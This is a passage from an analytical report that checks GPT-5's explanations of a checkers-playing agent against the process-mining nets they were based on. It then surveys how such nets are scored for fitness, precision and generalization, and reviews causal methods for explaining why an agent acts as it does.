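The printed template also refers to "this specific action" and "this alternative action" but has no place to name either action or give the board position. GPT-5 therefore had to choose which moves to explain and which to contrast them with. In a contrastive explanation, both actions must be possible in the same situation, and the template does not ensure this.

One of the closing rules requires every insight to be "mathematically or logically derivable" from the net. This instruction may well lead the language model to make fewer unsupported claims, but the pipeline has no later step that compares the text with the net and rejects sentences that break the rule.

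### The fourteen printed transitions

Qian and colleagues print GPT-5's text without such a comparison. The comparison below is this report's own reading of their published data. It uses the transitions listed in an appendix, nine for Red and five for White. These lists omit the places and arrows shown in the drawn nets.

| Side | Layer | Opponent's last move | Own move | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
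| Red | 1 | none | piece 2 left-down | 0 |
| Red | 1 | none | piece 2 left-up | 0 |
| Red | 1 | none | piece 3 left-down | 0 |
| Red | 2 | White 3 right-up | piece 1 left-up | 7 |
| Red | 2 | White 1 left-down | piece 2 left-up | 7 |
| Red | 2 | White 3 right-down | piece 2 left-down | 0 |
| Red | 2 | White 1 right-down | piece 3 right-up | 0 |
| Red | 3 | White 2 left-down | piece 1 left-up | 7 |
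| Red | 3 | White 1 left-up | piece 1 left-down | 0 |
| White | 1 | Red 2 left-down | piece 2 right-up | 0 |
| White | 2 | Red 2 left-up | piece 3 right-down | 0 |
| White | 2 | Red 2 right-up | piece 3 left-down | 0 |
| White | 2 | Red 3 left-down | piece 1 right-up | 0 |
| White | 2 | Red 3 left-down | piece 2 right-up | 7 |

These nets come from a simplified log, which the paper describes as ten events in the main text but ten games in the captions. Red's three different openings must come from at least three games, so if the log has ten events, it includes only a few moves from each game.

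The layers probably aren't successive turns, although GPT-5 refers to later layers as "subsequent turns". In the second layer, White's piece 1 moves left and Red's piece 3 moves right. If left is forward for Red, both pieces are moving backwards. Only kings can do that, and neither side can have a king by its second turn. In the sample game, Red gets its first king on its fifth turn. So either the simplified log skips moves, or the second layer mixes steps from different stages of the game. A move in the third layer may not have come soon after a move in the second, or even in the same game.

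### What GPT-5 wrote about Red

GPT-5 begins with the moves that Red chose. It writes that moving piece 1 or piece 2 left and up in the second layer is "driven by immediate reward optimization", because these moves yield seven points. The points are correct, but "or" misleadingly suggests that Red had both options in one position. Red moved piece 1 after White's piece 3 had gone right and up, and piece 2 after White's piece 1 had gone left and down. In the first layer, moving piece 2 left and up earns nothing.

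The larger problem is the word "driven", which makes a claim about Red's motive. The points show what Red gained after it had chosen a move. They would support a claim about motive only if Red regularly took points when it could, and the list of transitions doesn't show when scoring was possible. Six of Red's nine transitions earn no points. Red may have had no scoring move in those cases, or it may have passed one up for something better later.

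GPT-5 also writes that seven points correspond to results such as a capture or a crown. This is true of the game, but neither the net nor the printed template explains the points, and the template doesn't mention checkers. Either Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 more information than they printed, or it guessed correctly.

Red played both of the moves that it supposedly dismissed, piece 2 going left and down and piece 3 going right and up. Both appear in the second layer with zero points, as GPT-5 writes, but the log contains only moves that a player made, so no transition in the net can be a rejected move. As far as the list shows, Red didn't pass over these two in favour of the seven-point moves either, because the four moves in the second layer answer four different moves by White.

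The forward-looking part goes back to piece 2 moving left and down, which GPT-5 has just called dismissed, and now calls it "provident". It correctly notes that Red made this move after a right-down move by White and earned nothing. It then claims that the move is a "necessary precursor" to seven points later, and quotes as evidence the third-layer transition in which piece 1 earns them:

((2, left-down), (1, left-up), 7)

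GPT-5 seems to have mistaken a move by White for the first half of a plan by Red. The moves resemble a plan because piece 2 goes left and down, then piece 1 goes left and up and scores. But the first pair in every label is the opponent's last move, so the piece 2 in this transition is White's. It only happens to have the same number and direction as Red's piece 2 in the layer before. The arrows in the drawing might connect the two transitions in some other way, but there is no mention of arrows in GPT-5's explanation.

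Even with the right piece, calling the earlier move "necessary" would be too strong. In the parcel robot's net, the key is necessary because no run reaches the door without it. To establish the same for the checkers move, GPT-5 would have to show that every path to the seven points passes through it. A single path shows only that one move can come before the other. Red also earns seven points through two transitions in the second layer, so the "provident" move is not necessary for scoring in general.

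GPT-5's explanation also includes the claim that the model demonstrates "look-ahead" reasoning. This is true if it refers to Red, a search program that looks ahead on every turn. But a net of Red's moves would look the same if Red had learned those moves by rote.

### What GPT-5 wrote about White

GPT-5's first statement about White is the most accurate in the text. It says that if Red moves piece 3 left and down, White should move piece 2 right and up, because this can earn seven points. The last row of the table matches this in every detail, including Red's move. The statement describes the net correctly, but as a reason for White's choice it has the same weakness as the sentence about what drove Red.

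GPT-5 then names two rejected moves, piece 1 going right and up and piece 3 going right and down. White played both. White's piece 3 was answering a different move by Red, but piece 1's move and the seven-point move by piece 2 both came after Red's piece 3 went left and down, on separate occasions. Piece 1's move scored nothing. Apart from Red's openings, these are the only two transitions in either list that share an opponent's last move, so they are the closest GPT-5 had to a real contrast.

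But the contrast doesn't support the explanation. If the two positions were the same, White once passed up seven points, so it can't be choosing its moves by immediate reward. (techwithtim's program lets a player pass up a capture, although the usual rules of checkers forbid it.) If the positions were different, the seven points may not have been available when White moved piece 1, so comparing the two moves doesn't explain either of them.

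GPT-5's strategic advice for White contains an error. It recommends that when Red advances piece 3, White should move piece 2 left and up to secure seven points. White never makes this move in the printed transitions. "Piece 2 left-up" appears in White's list only once, as a move by Red. White earned the seven points by moving piece 2 right and up, as GPT-5 had written a few lines earlier. A player who followed the advice would move the piece in the wrong direction, and if left is backwards for White, the move would be illegal unless the piece was a king.

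GPT-5 suggests answering with piece 3 in "complex branches", such as those in which Red moves piece 2. Two transitions in the second layer match this suggestion, but neither earns any points. GPT-5 has just listed one of them, moving piece 3 right and down, as rejected for that reason. In the first layer, White instead answers a move by Red's piece 2 with its own piece 2.

Finally, GPT-5's output includes a recommendation to search the third and fourth layers for the path that yields a reward soonest, but the appendix lists only two layers for White. The recommendation also doesn't explain a strategy, since the reader still has to find one.

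GPT-5 copies nearly every piece, direction and score correctly, although it invents a move for White. Its unsupported claims are about motives, what was rejected and what was necessary, and these are the claims that turn a list of moves into a strategic explanation.

### The moves missing from the log

Qian and colleagues' first hypothesis is that process mining can capture "the complete decision-making space" that the player explores on each turn. The log can't confirm this because it records only one move per turn, while three ordinary pieces can have up to six simple moves between them and three kings up to 12. The visit counts and average results for the other moves are in the search tree but not in the log.

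Answering a why-not question requires the missing numbers. Suppose White had visited the move with piece 2 1,900 times, with good results, and the move with piece 1 only 400 times, with poor ones. "White preferred piece 2 because its simulations went better" would then be a real contrastive explanation that anyone could check. Systems that read the search tree directly start from such numbers. M2-PALE could record them too, for example by adding the second-most-visited move to each label, but this would create many more distinct labels and make the nets harder to read.

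The Petri net combines many games, so when two transitions compete for the same token, one may come from a position in which the other move was impossible. Only one of them can fire, which makes it easy to assume that the player considered both moves and rejected one, but the branch doesn't show this. Since the prompt requires a dismissed alternative and the net contains only branches, GPT-5 probably took the branches without points to be the dismissed ones.

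A why-not question makes sense only for Red's openings, since every game presumably starts from the same position. In the simplified log, Red opened by moving piece 2 left and down, piece 2 left and up, or piece 3 left and down, and it could have chosen any of these in each game. But all three transitions earn zero points, so the net contains no reason to prefer one. The choice may be due to chance, because the simulations are partly random. GPT-5 doesn't discuss the openings.

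### Stated limits and the planned study

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated the nets almost entirely by whether they could replay the recorded games, and that they based the explanations on the points earned by single moves rather than on the chance of winning. A player might give up a piece to win the game four moves later, and the log would record the sacrifice as worth nothing. They suggest relating moves to the final win rate, which would come closer to explaining why a move was good.

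The third limitation, which Qian and colleagues concede, is that the role of minimax remains largely unexplored, even though the introduction presents M2-PALE as a way to explain how random simulation and minimax work together. The event labels don't record whether a move came from a forced win found by minimax or from random play, so neither the net nor GPT-5 could tell the two apart. The paper doesn't list the absence of rejected moves or the lack of any check on GPT-5's text as limitations.

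For larger boards, with six or 12 pieces a side, Qian and colleagues propose reducing the search by keeping only the moves with the highest immediate score. In their example, 12 moves score between zero and ten points, and the player keeps the three that score ten. This would speed up the agent but also change how it chooses moves. Explaining its moves by immediate reward would then be partly correct, because the program would discard every lower-scoring move before comparing the rest. It would consider the zero-point moves that GPT-5 labels provident only when no available move scored points.

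No one has yet tested the explanations on readers. Qian and colleagues plan to have people play Red against the program with the help of GPT-5's text and to measure the win rate over 100 games. They don't mention a comparison group playing without the text, which they would need to attribute any wins to it. A higher win rate would show that the advice is useful, but not that it describes the program accurately. People might win more often by taking pieces whenever they can, even if the program chose its own moves for different reasons.

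## How well does the process model describe the agent?

Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 the Inductive Miner's nets because these could replay every recorded game. That alone doesn't show that the nets describe the player well, since a net that allows nearly any sequence of moves can also replay every game while containing almost no information about how the player behaves.

*Generalization in Automated Process Discovery* (2022) distinguishes three things that an analyst can compare: the event log, the process model and the system, meaning the true process behind the log. Here the system is the agent. Readers of an explanation want to know how closely the model matches the agent, but most measures compare the model with the log, because the log is usually all that an analyst has. Fitness, how much of the log the model can reproduce, and precision, how much unrecorded behaviour it excludes,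 are two of the four standard measures. The other two are:

- Generalization is how likely it is that new runs of the same agent will fit the model.
- Simplicity is how easy the model is to take in, measured for instance by its number of nodes and arrows.

Precision and generalization pull against each other, since a model that leaves room for new runs has to allow something the log doesn't contain.

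### Replay and alignment

The older way to measure fitness is to replay each run on the Petri net with tokens. If a step occurs while one of its input places is empty, the replay program adds the missing token and carries on. At the end it counts the tokens left over. With *p* tokens produced, *c* consumed, *m* missing and *r* remaining, the fitness is

½(1 − *m*/*c*) + ½(1 − *r*/*p*).

The Alpha Miner's net for the parcel robot, with an artificial start and end, requires a wait in every run. When the program replays a run of key, door and parcel on this net, the steps consume seven tokens and produce seven. The program has to add one of the consumed tokens before the door can open, and one of the produced tokens remains because the robot never waits. The fitness of this run is therefore 6/7, or about 0.86.

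This method usually overestimates fitness when a net fits badly, according to van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*. The added tokens pile up and allow later steps that the net should have blocked. They propose alignments instead. An alignment pairs the recorded run with a complete run through the model and leaves a gap wherever one of them has a step that the other lacks:

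| Recorded run | key | (gap) | door | parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run through the net | key | wait | door | parcel |

Each gap costs one point, and the program looks for the alignment with the lowest total cost. To turn costs into a score between 0 and 1, it divides them by the cost of matching nothing at all:

fitness = 1 − total cost / (events in the log + runs × length of the model's shortest run).

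Each of the six runs without a wait adds one penalty point. The log has 34 events, and the shortest run through this net has four steps, so the fitness is 1 − 6/(34 + 10 × 4), or about 0.92. This score is high even though the net cannot reproduce six of the ten runs. In an example by van der Aalst and colleagues, a model of a reimbursement process scores 0.8 although only 455 of the 1,391 recorded cases fit it completely.

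### Why the Inductive Miner always fits

The Alpha Miner derives the places in its net from pairs of neighbouring steps and does not check the finished net against the log. The algorithm came with formal guarantees, but Küsters and van der Aalst (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Alpha Algorithm To Enable Real-Life Process Discovery Applications* that it has trouble with exceptional behaviour and short loops. Their successor, Alpha+++, overcomes many of these limits. The Alpha Miner's nets can also contain deadlocks (*Process Discovery for Structured Program Synthesis*, 2020). Van der Aalst uses a small log in *Foundations of Process Discovery* to show that a step that can directly follow itself gets no places, so it stays unconnected to the rest of the net and can fire at any time. Short loops are likely in a checkers endgame, where two kings may shuffle back and forth for many turns.

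When the Inductive Miner divides the steps into groups, it splits the log to match. For the parcel robot, the first split gives three smaller logs. The first contains only keys and waits: six runs of (key), two of (wait, key) and two of (key, wait). The second contains ten doors, and the third contains ten parcels. The algorithm then splits the first log again, into a log with ten runs of (key) and a log with four waits and six empty runs. Because of the empty runs, it makes the wait optional.

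This procedure guarantees perfect fitness. A model of a single step can reproduce a log that contains only that step. The algorithm accepts a split only if recombining the pieces, for example in sequence or side by side, can restore every run it divided. The combined model therefore fits the whole log if each smaller model fits its own part. When no split works, the algorithm can always use a model that allows the remaining steps in any order and any number, which also fits. The basic version has this guarantee, but versions that filter out rare behaviour do not, and van der Aalst mentions faster versions with fewer guarantees.

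### A model that fits everything

The fallback is called a flower model. For the parcel robot, it is a net with four transitions and no places, so each of the four steps can happen at any time. It can replay all ten runs, so its fitness is 1, but it can also replay a run in which the robot picks up the parcel five times and then fetches the key.

Precision distinguishes the flower model from a useful one. One way to calculate it is to take every point that a recorded run reached, count the different next steps in the log, and divide by the number of next steps the model allows there. The calculation weights each point by the number of times runs reached it and leaves out the end of each run, where no step follows.

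| Steps so far | Runs | Next steps in the log | Allowed by the flower model | Allowed by the directly-follows graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| key | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| wait | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| key, door | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| key, wait | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| wait, key | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| key, wait, door | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| wait, key, door | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total, weighted by runs** | 34 | 52 | 136 | 58 |

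The flower model scores 52/136, or about 0.38, and the directly-follows graph scores 52/58, or about 0.90. The exact Petri net allows only what the log contains, so it scores 52/52. Van der Aalst and colleagues average the ratios instead of dividing the totals, which gives the graph 31/34, or about 0.91, and leaves the flower model at 0.38.

The graph has a high precision of 0.90, but it allows the robot to go through a locked door without the key. This error accounts for only two of the 58 allowed steps, because only two runs reached the point where it could happen. Precision measures how much extra behaviour a model allows, but does not account for how badly that behaviour would mislead a reader.

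The Inductive Miner's nets can lose precision even when the algorithm doesn't need the fallback. The algorithm builds models out of nested blocks, and *Unlocking Non-Block-Structured Decisions* (2025) describes processes that such blocks cannot express and extends the algorithm to handle some of them. Links between distant steps are especially hard to express. Suppose another robot makes ten runs. In five it takes the front-door key, crosses the yard and opens the front door, and in the other five it does the same with the back-door key and the back door. The Inductive Miner produces a choice of keys, then the yard, then a choice of doors, so the model lets the robot take the front-door key and open the back door. Fitness is 1 and precision is 40/50, or 0.80. The model has lost the connection between the first step and the last, which is the kind of connection that a distal explanation describes.

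### Runs that the log doesn't contain

A model with perfect fitness and precision may simply be a list of the recorded runs. To measure how well a model would cope with new ones, van der Aalst and colleagues estimate, for each state of the model, how likely the next visit is to bring a step that nobody has yet seen there. If the log visits a state *n* times and shows *w* different next steps, the estimate is

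*w*(*w* + 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

or 1 if *n* is less than *w* + 2. Generalization is 1 minus the average of this estimate over all events.

The flower model has a single state, which the runs in the robot's log visit 34 times, with four different next steps. The estimated probability that the next visit leads to a new step is 20/1,122, so generalization is about 0.98. A tree with a separate branch for each way a run can unfold scores only 0.65, because some of its branches have just two runs each.

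| Model of the parcel robot | Fitness | Precision | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower model | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Directly-follows graph | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tree of recorded runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Fitness is the only column in which the three models agree, so it is no help in choosing between them.

This estimate depends heavily on how often runs repeat. In the reimbursement example, a model that lists all 21 recorded variants scores 0.99, because a few variants account for most of the cases. If each variant had occurred only once, the same model would score 0.12. Checkers games with 80 or more moves per side will hardly ever repeat, so a model that lists them would score badly.

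*Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) measures generalization more directly. It splits the log into parts, discovers a model from all but one part, and checks how well the model fits the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the results. It describes generalization as a property of the algorithm on a given log, not of a single model. Generalization is easier to test for a game-playing program than for an office process, because an analyst can have the program play another 100 games and replay them on the net already discovered.

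### The scores of the checkers nets

Qian and colleagues measured only fitness. The Inductive Miner's nets scored 1.00 in all nine tests, for both sides. The Alpha Miner's trace fitness, the score for whole games, ranged from 0.09 to 1.00:

| Setting varied | Value | Red | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search rounds | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Search rounds | 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Search rounds | 3,000 (maximum) | 0.15 | 0.12 |
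| Simulation depth | 10 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Simulation depth | 20 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Simulation depth | 30 (maximum) | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Minimax depth | 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Minimax depth | 2 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Minimax depth | 3 (maximum) | 1.00 | 0.21 |

In the lowest-scoring test, White's games averaged 64.2 moves and the average alignment cost was 59.4, so the net could match fewer than one move in ten.

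The quality of the Alpha Miner's nets depends on more than the player's settings, which Qian and colleagues expected to affect it. The three rows marked "maximum" come from logs of the same player with identical settings, yet their scores range from 0.12 to 1.00.

The Inductive Miner's perfect scores also can't support the hypothesis that the nets capture the player's decision-making. Qian and colleagues call a net "fitting" if all its fitness values are 1. *Process Discovery using Inductive Miner and Decomposition* (2016), which they cite for this distinction, lists as an advantage of the Inductive Miner that its model always fits. A program that chose its moves at random would therefore also have scored 1.00. The scores do show that the Inductive Miner is a safer choice than the Alpha Miner for anyone who wants a net without missing moves.

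Precision would have been more informative. Qian and colleagues measured neither precision nor generalization, citing technical constraints in ProM. They could at least have tested generalization by holding back some games and replaying them with the tools they already used. Precision may well be low, because each label can follow many others in such a game and the algorithm may often need its fallback. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports precision of only 0.10 to 0.46 for Inductive Miner nets with nearly perfect fitness on logs of language-model agents.

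### Errors in the printed results

The text and tables of the M2-PALE paper disagree in several places. The text says that both of Red's nets at 3,000 search rounds had perfect fitness, but the tables give the Alpha Miner's net, Model 13, a trace fitness of 0.15. The text also says that White's Alpha Miner net at simulation depth 10 had perfect fitness, but the tables give it 0.14. At minimax depth 1, the text says that Red's net fails and White's succeeds, but the tables show the reverse. Summaries later in the same appendix agree with the tables, so the tables are probably right.

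In the tables, the columns for simulation depths 10 and 20 are the same except for two differences of 0.01. Even the calculation times match to a hundredth of a millisecond for three of the four nets. Two separate sets of 100 games could not produce this, so one column is almost certainly a copy of the other, and the paper contains no usable result for one of the two depths.

ProM may also have scored far fewer games than the 100 per test that the paper reports. In six of the nine tests, the average length ends in a zero for both sides, as in 65.90 and 65.20. An average over ten games always ends in a zero when written to two decimals, but an average over 100 games can end in any digit. The other three tests have averages such as 108.33 and 78.87, which would fit six and 15 games.

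Another column gives an unexplained number of states for each net. For the Inductive Miner, it is always within 20 of 200,000, which looks like a limit at which the alignment program stops searching. If so, the scores of 1.00 rest more on the algorithm's guarantee than on a completed measurement. For the nine Alpha Miner nets with perfect fitness, the number is always exactly 1. Either these nets hardly restrict the order of moves, like a flower model, or the replay did not work properly.

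GPT-5 received the simplified nets instead of these, and the paper gives no fitness values for them. The paper prints six sample events from each side's simplified log, but only three of Red's and none of White's appear among that side's transitions. Unless the printed lists are incomplete, the simplified nets can't replay even the sample games, although Qian and colleagues write that the simplification does not sacrifice "behavioral accuracy".

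### What the labels leave out

All four measures start from the log, so they can't detect information that was lost when the analyst made it. In an extreme case, the analyst might rename every event in the parcel robot's log "step". A model consisting of one repeatable step would then have fitness 1, precision 1 and generalization of almost 1, and no model could be simpler, but it would show only that the robot does something several times.

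M2-PALE's labels are less extreme, but they replace board squares with directions, so each of the opponent's 13 possible last moves stands for an average of 50 million arrangements of the six pieces. The net represents all of these as the same situation, even though a reply with piece 2 wins a piece in some and loses one in others. A higher precision score wouldn't remove this problem, because the score depends on a log that merges the positions too.

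Recording the exact squares would cause the opposite problem. Nearly every event after the opening would get its own label, the net would become a list of games, and any new game would soon contain an event that the net lacks. Some abstraction is therefore necessary, and the best features to keep are those that the explanation will mention. Since GPT-5's explanations are about points, a label could include whether the player had a scoring move available. The net would then show whether the player ever passed up points, but it would need more transitions.

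### What a perfect fitness score supports

If a model has perfect fitness, it allows every recorded run, so anything it rules out never happened in those runs. The parcel robot's Petri net rules out opening the door before having the key, so an explainer can write that the robot never did this in the ten recorded runs. The flower model also has perfect fitness, but it rules nothing out and so can't support such a statement.

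Statements about what did happen are harder to support, because a model with perfect fitness may allow sequences that never occurred, such as the run without the key in the directly-follows graph. The model also needs perfect precision before an explainer can reliably read sequences from it. Single steps are more reliable, because the discovery algorithms create a transition only for a label that occurs in the log. Each label in M2-PALE combines the opponent's move, the reply and the points, so a sentence about one transition is reliable if the language model copies it correctly. A sentence that connects two transitions, such as GPT-5's claim about a "necessary precursor", may be false even if both are copied correctly.

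Predictions need evidence of generalization as well. M2-PALE's third task is to give a strategy in future scenarios, but Qian and colleagues did not measure how well their nets fit games outside the log. Fitness could justify, at most, a claim about the games already played, such as "in these games, White never did this".

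## Can a record of what an agent did show why it did it?

In all ten of its recorded runs, the parcel robot fetched the key before it opened the door. Prose about these runs can easily slide between three different claims:

- The robot opened the door after it fetched the key.
- The robot needed the key to open the door.
- The robot fetched the key in order to open the door.

The log establishes only the claim about order. A single run in which the door opened without the key would have refuted the claim about need, just as the six runs without a wait show that the door doesn't need a wait. But ten runs with the key can't prove that the door needs it, since the door may have been unlocked all along. One way to test the claim would be to compare how often the door opens with and without the key, but the log has no runs without it.

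An experimenter can fill this gap by intervening, which means changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. If the experimenter takes the key from the robot just before it reaches the door, and the door stays shut, the lock needs the key. Hiding the key before the run starts is a less clear test, because the robot might keep searching for the key and never try the door. The door would then stay shut because of the robot's policy, not the lock.

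Testing the claim about purpose requires a different intervention. The experimenter could leave the door open and see whether the robot still fetches the key. If it does, it may be acting out of habit, or its training may have rewarded it for holding the key. Such a robot could produce the same ten runs as one that fetches the key to open the door.

### Causes from timestamps

Managers use process models to decide what to change in a business, so they need to know whether one task causes another or only comes before it. *The WHY in Business Processes* (Fournier, Limonad and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank where accepting a loan triggers two parallel tasks, emailing the client and archiving the file. Archiving usually takes longer, so the log tends to show acceptance, email and archiving in that order, and a discovery algorithm may draw them as a chain. A manager who reads the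 arrows as causes might speed up the emails to get files archived sooner, which would not work.

To find out which arrows reflect causes, Fournier and colleagues use the times in the log. By their definition, task B causally depends on task A if the time of A determines the time of B, and not the other way round. They look for such dependence with LiNGAM (Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model), an existing algorithm for causal discovery, which means inferring a graph of causes from data. For two tasks, LiNGAM fits the equation

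*t*(B) = β · *t*(A) + *e*,

where *e* is noise, meaning everything else that affects the time of B. It then checks whether the errors of this prediction are independent of *t*(A), and repeats the procedure with A and B swapped. In the true direction, the errors are pure noise and have nothing to do with the cause. In the wrong direction, they usually vary with the supposed cause.

Suppose the parcel robot has the key after either 10 or 12 seconds and then takes either 5 or 6 seconds to open the door, with all four combinations equally likely:

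| Key (s) | Door (s) | Error when predicting door from key | Error when predicting key from door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 10 | 16 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| 12 | 17 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| 12 | 18 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

Predicting the door's time from the key's time produces the same errors whether the robot had the key after 10 seconds or 12, while predicting the key's time from the door's time produces a different error for each door time. LiNGAM would therefore identify the key's time as the cause of the door's time. If the times followed a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the errors would be independent in both directions and the algorithm couldn't determine which time causes the other, which is why its name includes "non-Gaussian".

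LiNGAM also assumes that the relationships are linear, that no task causes itself through a loop, and that the log contains every common cause. The last assumption is hard to guarantee, because the log may not record something like a weak battery that slows the robot on every stretch of its route. Fournier and colleagues also run the algorithm on one pair of tasks at a time, so it can miss a common cause even when the log contains it. The times of the email and the archiving both shift with the time of acceptance, and when given only those two tasks, the algorithm may wrongly infer that one influences the other. Their method can avoid the problem here by measuring times from the preceding task instead of from the start of the case.

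Even if every assumption holds, the time of one task can depend on the time of another that it doesn't require. If the robot goes straight from the key to the door, any delay in fetching the key makes it reach the door later, even if the door is unlocked. The problem is worse in turn-based games, because each turn begins when the last one ends. If Qian and colleagues had added timestamps to their checkers logs, LiNGAM would probably have found that every move depends on all the earlier ones. The method is more useful for casting doubt on arrows, such as the one from email to archiving, than for proving that one step needs another.

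*How well can a large language model explain business processes* (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) describes an officer who finds a car parked in a hazardous place, submits an extended fine and calls a tow truck. The truck always arrives after the officer has submitted the fine, so the discovered process model puts the truck's arrival after the fine, but the causal graph has no arrow between them. The researchers gave GPT-4 both graphs, along with scores for how strongly features such as the choice of towing company predicted the outcome, and asked why these fines take so long to process. A language model given only the process model could easily have written that the truck has to wait for the paperwork. In a survey of 49 people, explanations that used such added knowledge seemed more faithful but harder to interpret.

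### Causes in the agent's own calculation

A causal graph of timestamps contains nothing about what the agent wants. Some agents do store this explicitly. A planner that works with a Markov decision process, the kind of problem that reinforcement learning also starts from, chooses its actions by calculating how much each state is worth:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)].

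Here *T* is the transition probability, *R* is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over all possible next states *s*′.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) turns this calculation into a structural causal model. The model's variables are the rewards, probabilities and values, and the event to explain is the agent's choice of action. A second model connects the features of the current state to the action. Both models represent how the agent chooses an action, unlike Madumal and colleagues' action influence models, which represent how the world responds to one.

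A set of variables is a "weak cause" of an action if changing it, perhaps together with some other variables, would make the agent choose differently, while changing only those other variables would not. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of other variables that have to change too. A variable therefore scores 1 if changing it alone can change the action, and ½ if one other variable has to change with it. The algorithm, MeanRESP, averages such scores over many alternative settings, so its results usually fall in between.

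In a case study, a robot that will soon break down stands at a junction and turns left. When the robot loses one point for a repair, the causes of the turn are the rewards at goal 1 (responsibility 0.30) and goal 3 (0.55). When it gains two points for a repair instead, it makes the same turn, but the reward at goal 1 is no longer a cause. The robot is now heading to a service point to be repaired again and again. It will never reach goal 1, so the reward there doesn't affect the turn.

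The recorded step is the same in both cases, including the robot's position and the time left before it breaks down. Only someone who can vary the rewards could discover that the reasons differ. A longer log would show the endless repairs, but not the reason for them. Nashed and colleagues point out that the explanation also reveals a possible mistake by whoever set the rewards.

If the parcel robot were a planner of this kind, its designer could test its purpose similarly by setting the reward for the parcel to zero and recalculating. If the robot then left the key alone, the parcel's reward would be a cause of fetching the key. This comes close to what people mean by "in order to", because it shows that the choice depended on the value of the result.

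The test requires access to the agent's rewards and expectations. With a neural network, an analyst can still change the inputs and see whether the action changes, but the network has no separate, readable variables for rewards and expectations. Even for a planner, the method explains only the agent's choices. It can show why the robot turned left, but not why it then slid onto one square rather than another.

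The number of combinations to check also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so larger problems require sampling. Nashed and colleagues prove that any cause found by sampling meets their definition, although sampling can miss causes. The chance of missing a cause with responsibility ρ after *n* samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. For goal 1's reward, which has a responsibility of 0.30, that chance is under 3% after ten samples.

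### Questions put to a simulator

When an agent's calculation is out of reach, an analyst can put the agent in altered circumstances and see what it does. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model choose the alterations. They tested their system, AXIS, on driving. A user might ask why vehicle 0 changed lanes to the left. The language model receives a description of the scene, in which a program has already translated steering and acceleration into manoeuvres such as "slow down" or "change lane". It then sends a query to a driving simulator:

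| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| Add | Puts in a new vehicle with a given start and goal |
| Remove | Runs the scene without a given vehicle |
| What if | Makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre at a given time |
| What | Returns what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

The simulator runs the altered scene, in which the other vehicles can react, and returns their movements and the rewards of the vehicle in question. The language model then writes a provisional explanation and either sends another query or stops. After at most ten rounds, it writes a final explanation based on all the results. For the lane change, the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote that vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when the simulator kept vehicle 1 from manoeuvring, and did not need to avoid anything when vehicle 1 was absent.

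A language model that only imagines the altered scene is less reliable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour. The models confidently stated what would have changed that behaviour, but they were often wrong. Their explanations helped weaker models predict the behaviour but misled stronger ones.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios, some of which included irrational drivers or hidden vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, graded the explanations. It rated their correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing them with an expert's explanation. It also used them to predict the vehicle's goal and next action, choosing from four options each time. The table compares explanations by each language model alone with those it produced using AXIS:

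| Model | Correctness | Goals predicted | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, Claude predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions, so the language models' own explanations hardly helped it. AXIS improved goal prediction for four of the five models, but action prediction got worse for three. The paper's abstract describes action prediction as "improved or comparable". This is defensible only because the samples are so small. All the percentages for the five models are multiples of 1/22, so each model probably explained 22 questions. GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% would then be three more correct answers.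 Only Llama's improvement in action prediction is clearly larger than the margin of error.

Correctness rose for all five models, but the comparison gave AXIS an advantage. AXIS ran for about five rounds per question on average, and Gyevnár and colleagues reported the explanation from the round with the best combined score for correctness and the grader's preference. The baseline had only one attempt. Someone using AXIS on a real question would not have an expert's answer to help them pick the best round. The goal and action predictions are the fairer test because they were not used to choose the round.

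The paper also attributes DeepSeek-V3's low correctness to its neglect of the "remove" and "what if" queries, the most useful ones for finding causes. But DeepSeek-V3 also had the lowest correctness without AXIS, and it gained more from AXIS than any model except o4-mini. Llama's questioning was also weak in the seventh round, when it tended to remove a vehicle unrelated to its earlier questions and then base its explanation on that result alone.

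AXIS needs a simulator that can override an agent's actions and otherwise runs the agent's real policy. If the simulated drivers behave differently from the real ones, the answers are about the simulated drivers. The analyst must also be able to specify the alternative action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is hard for agents that act by writing text, because their actions are often only implicit in what they write.

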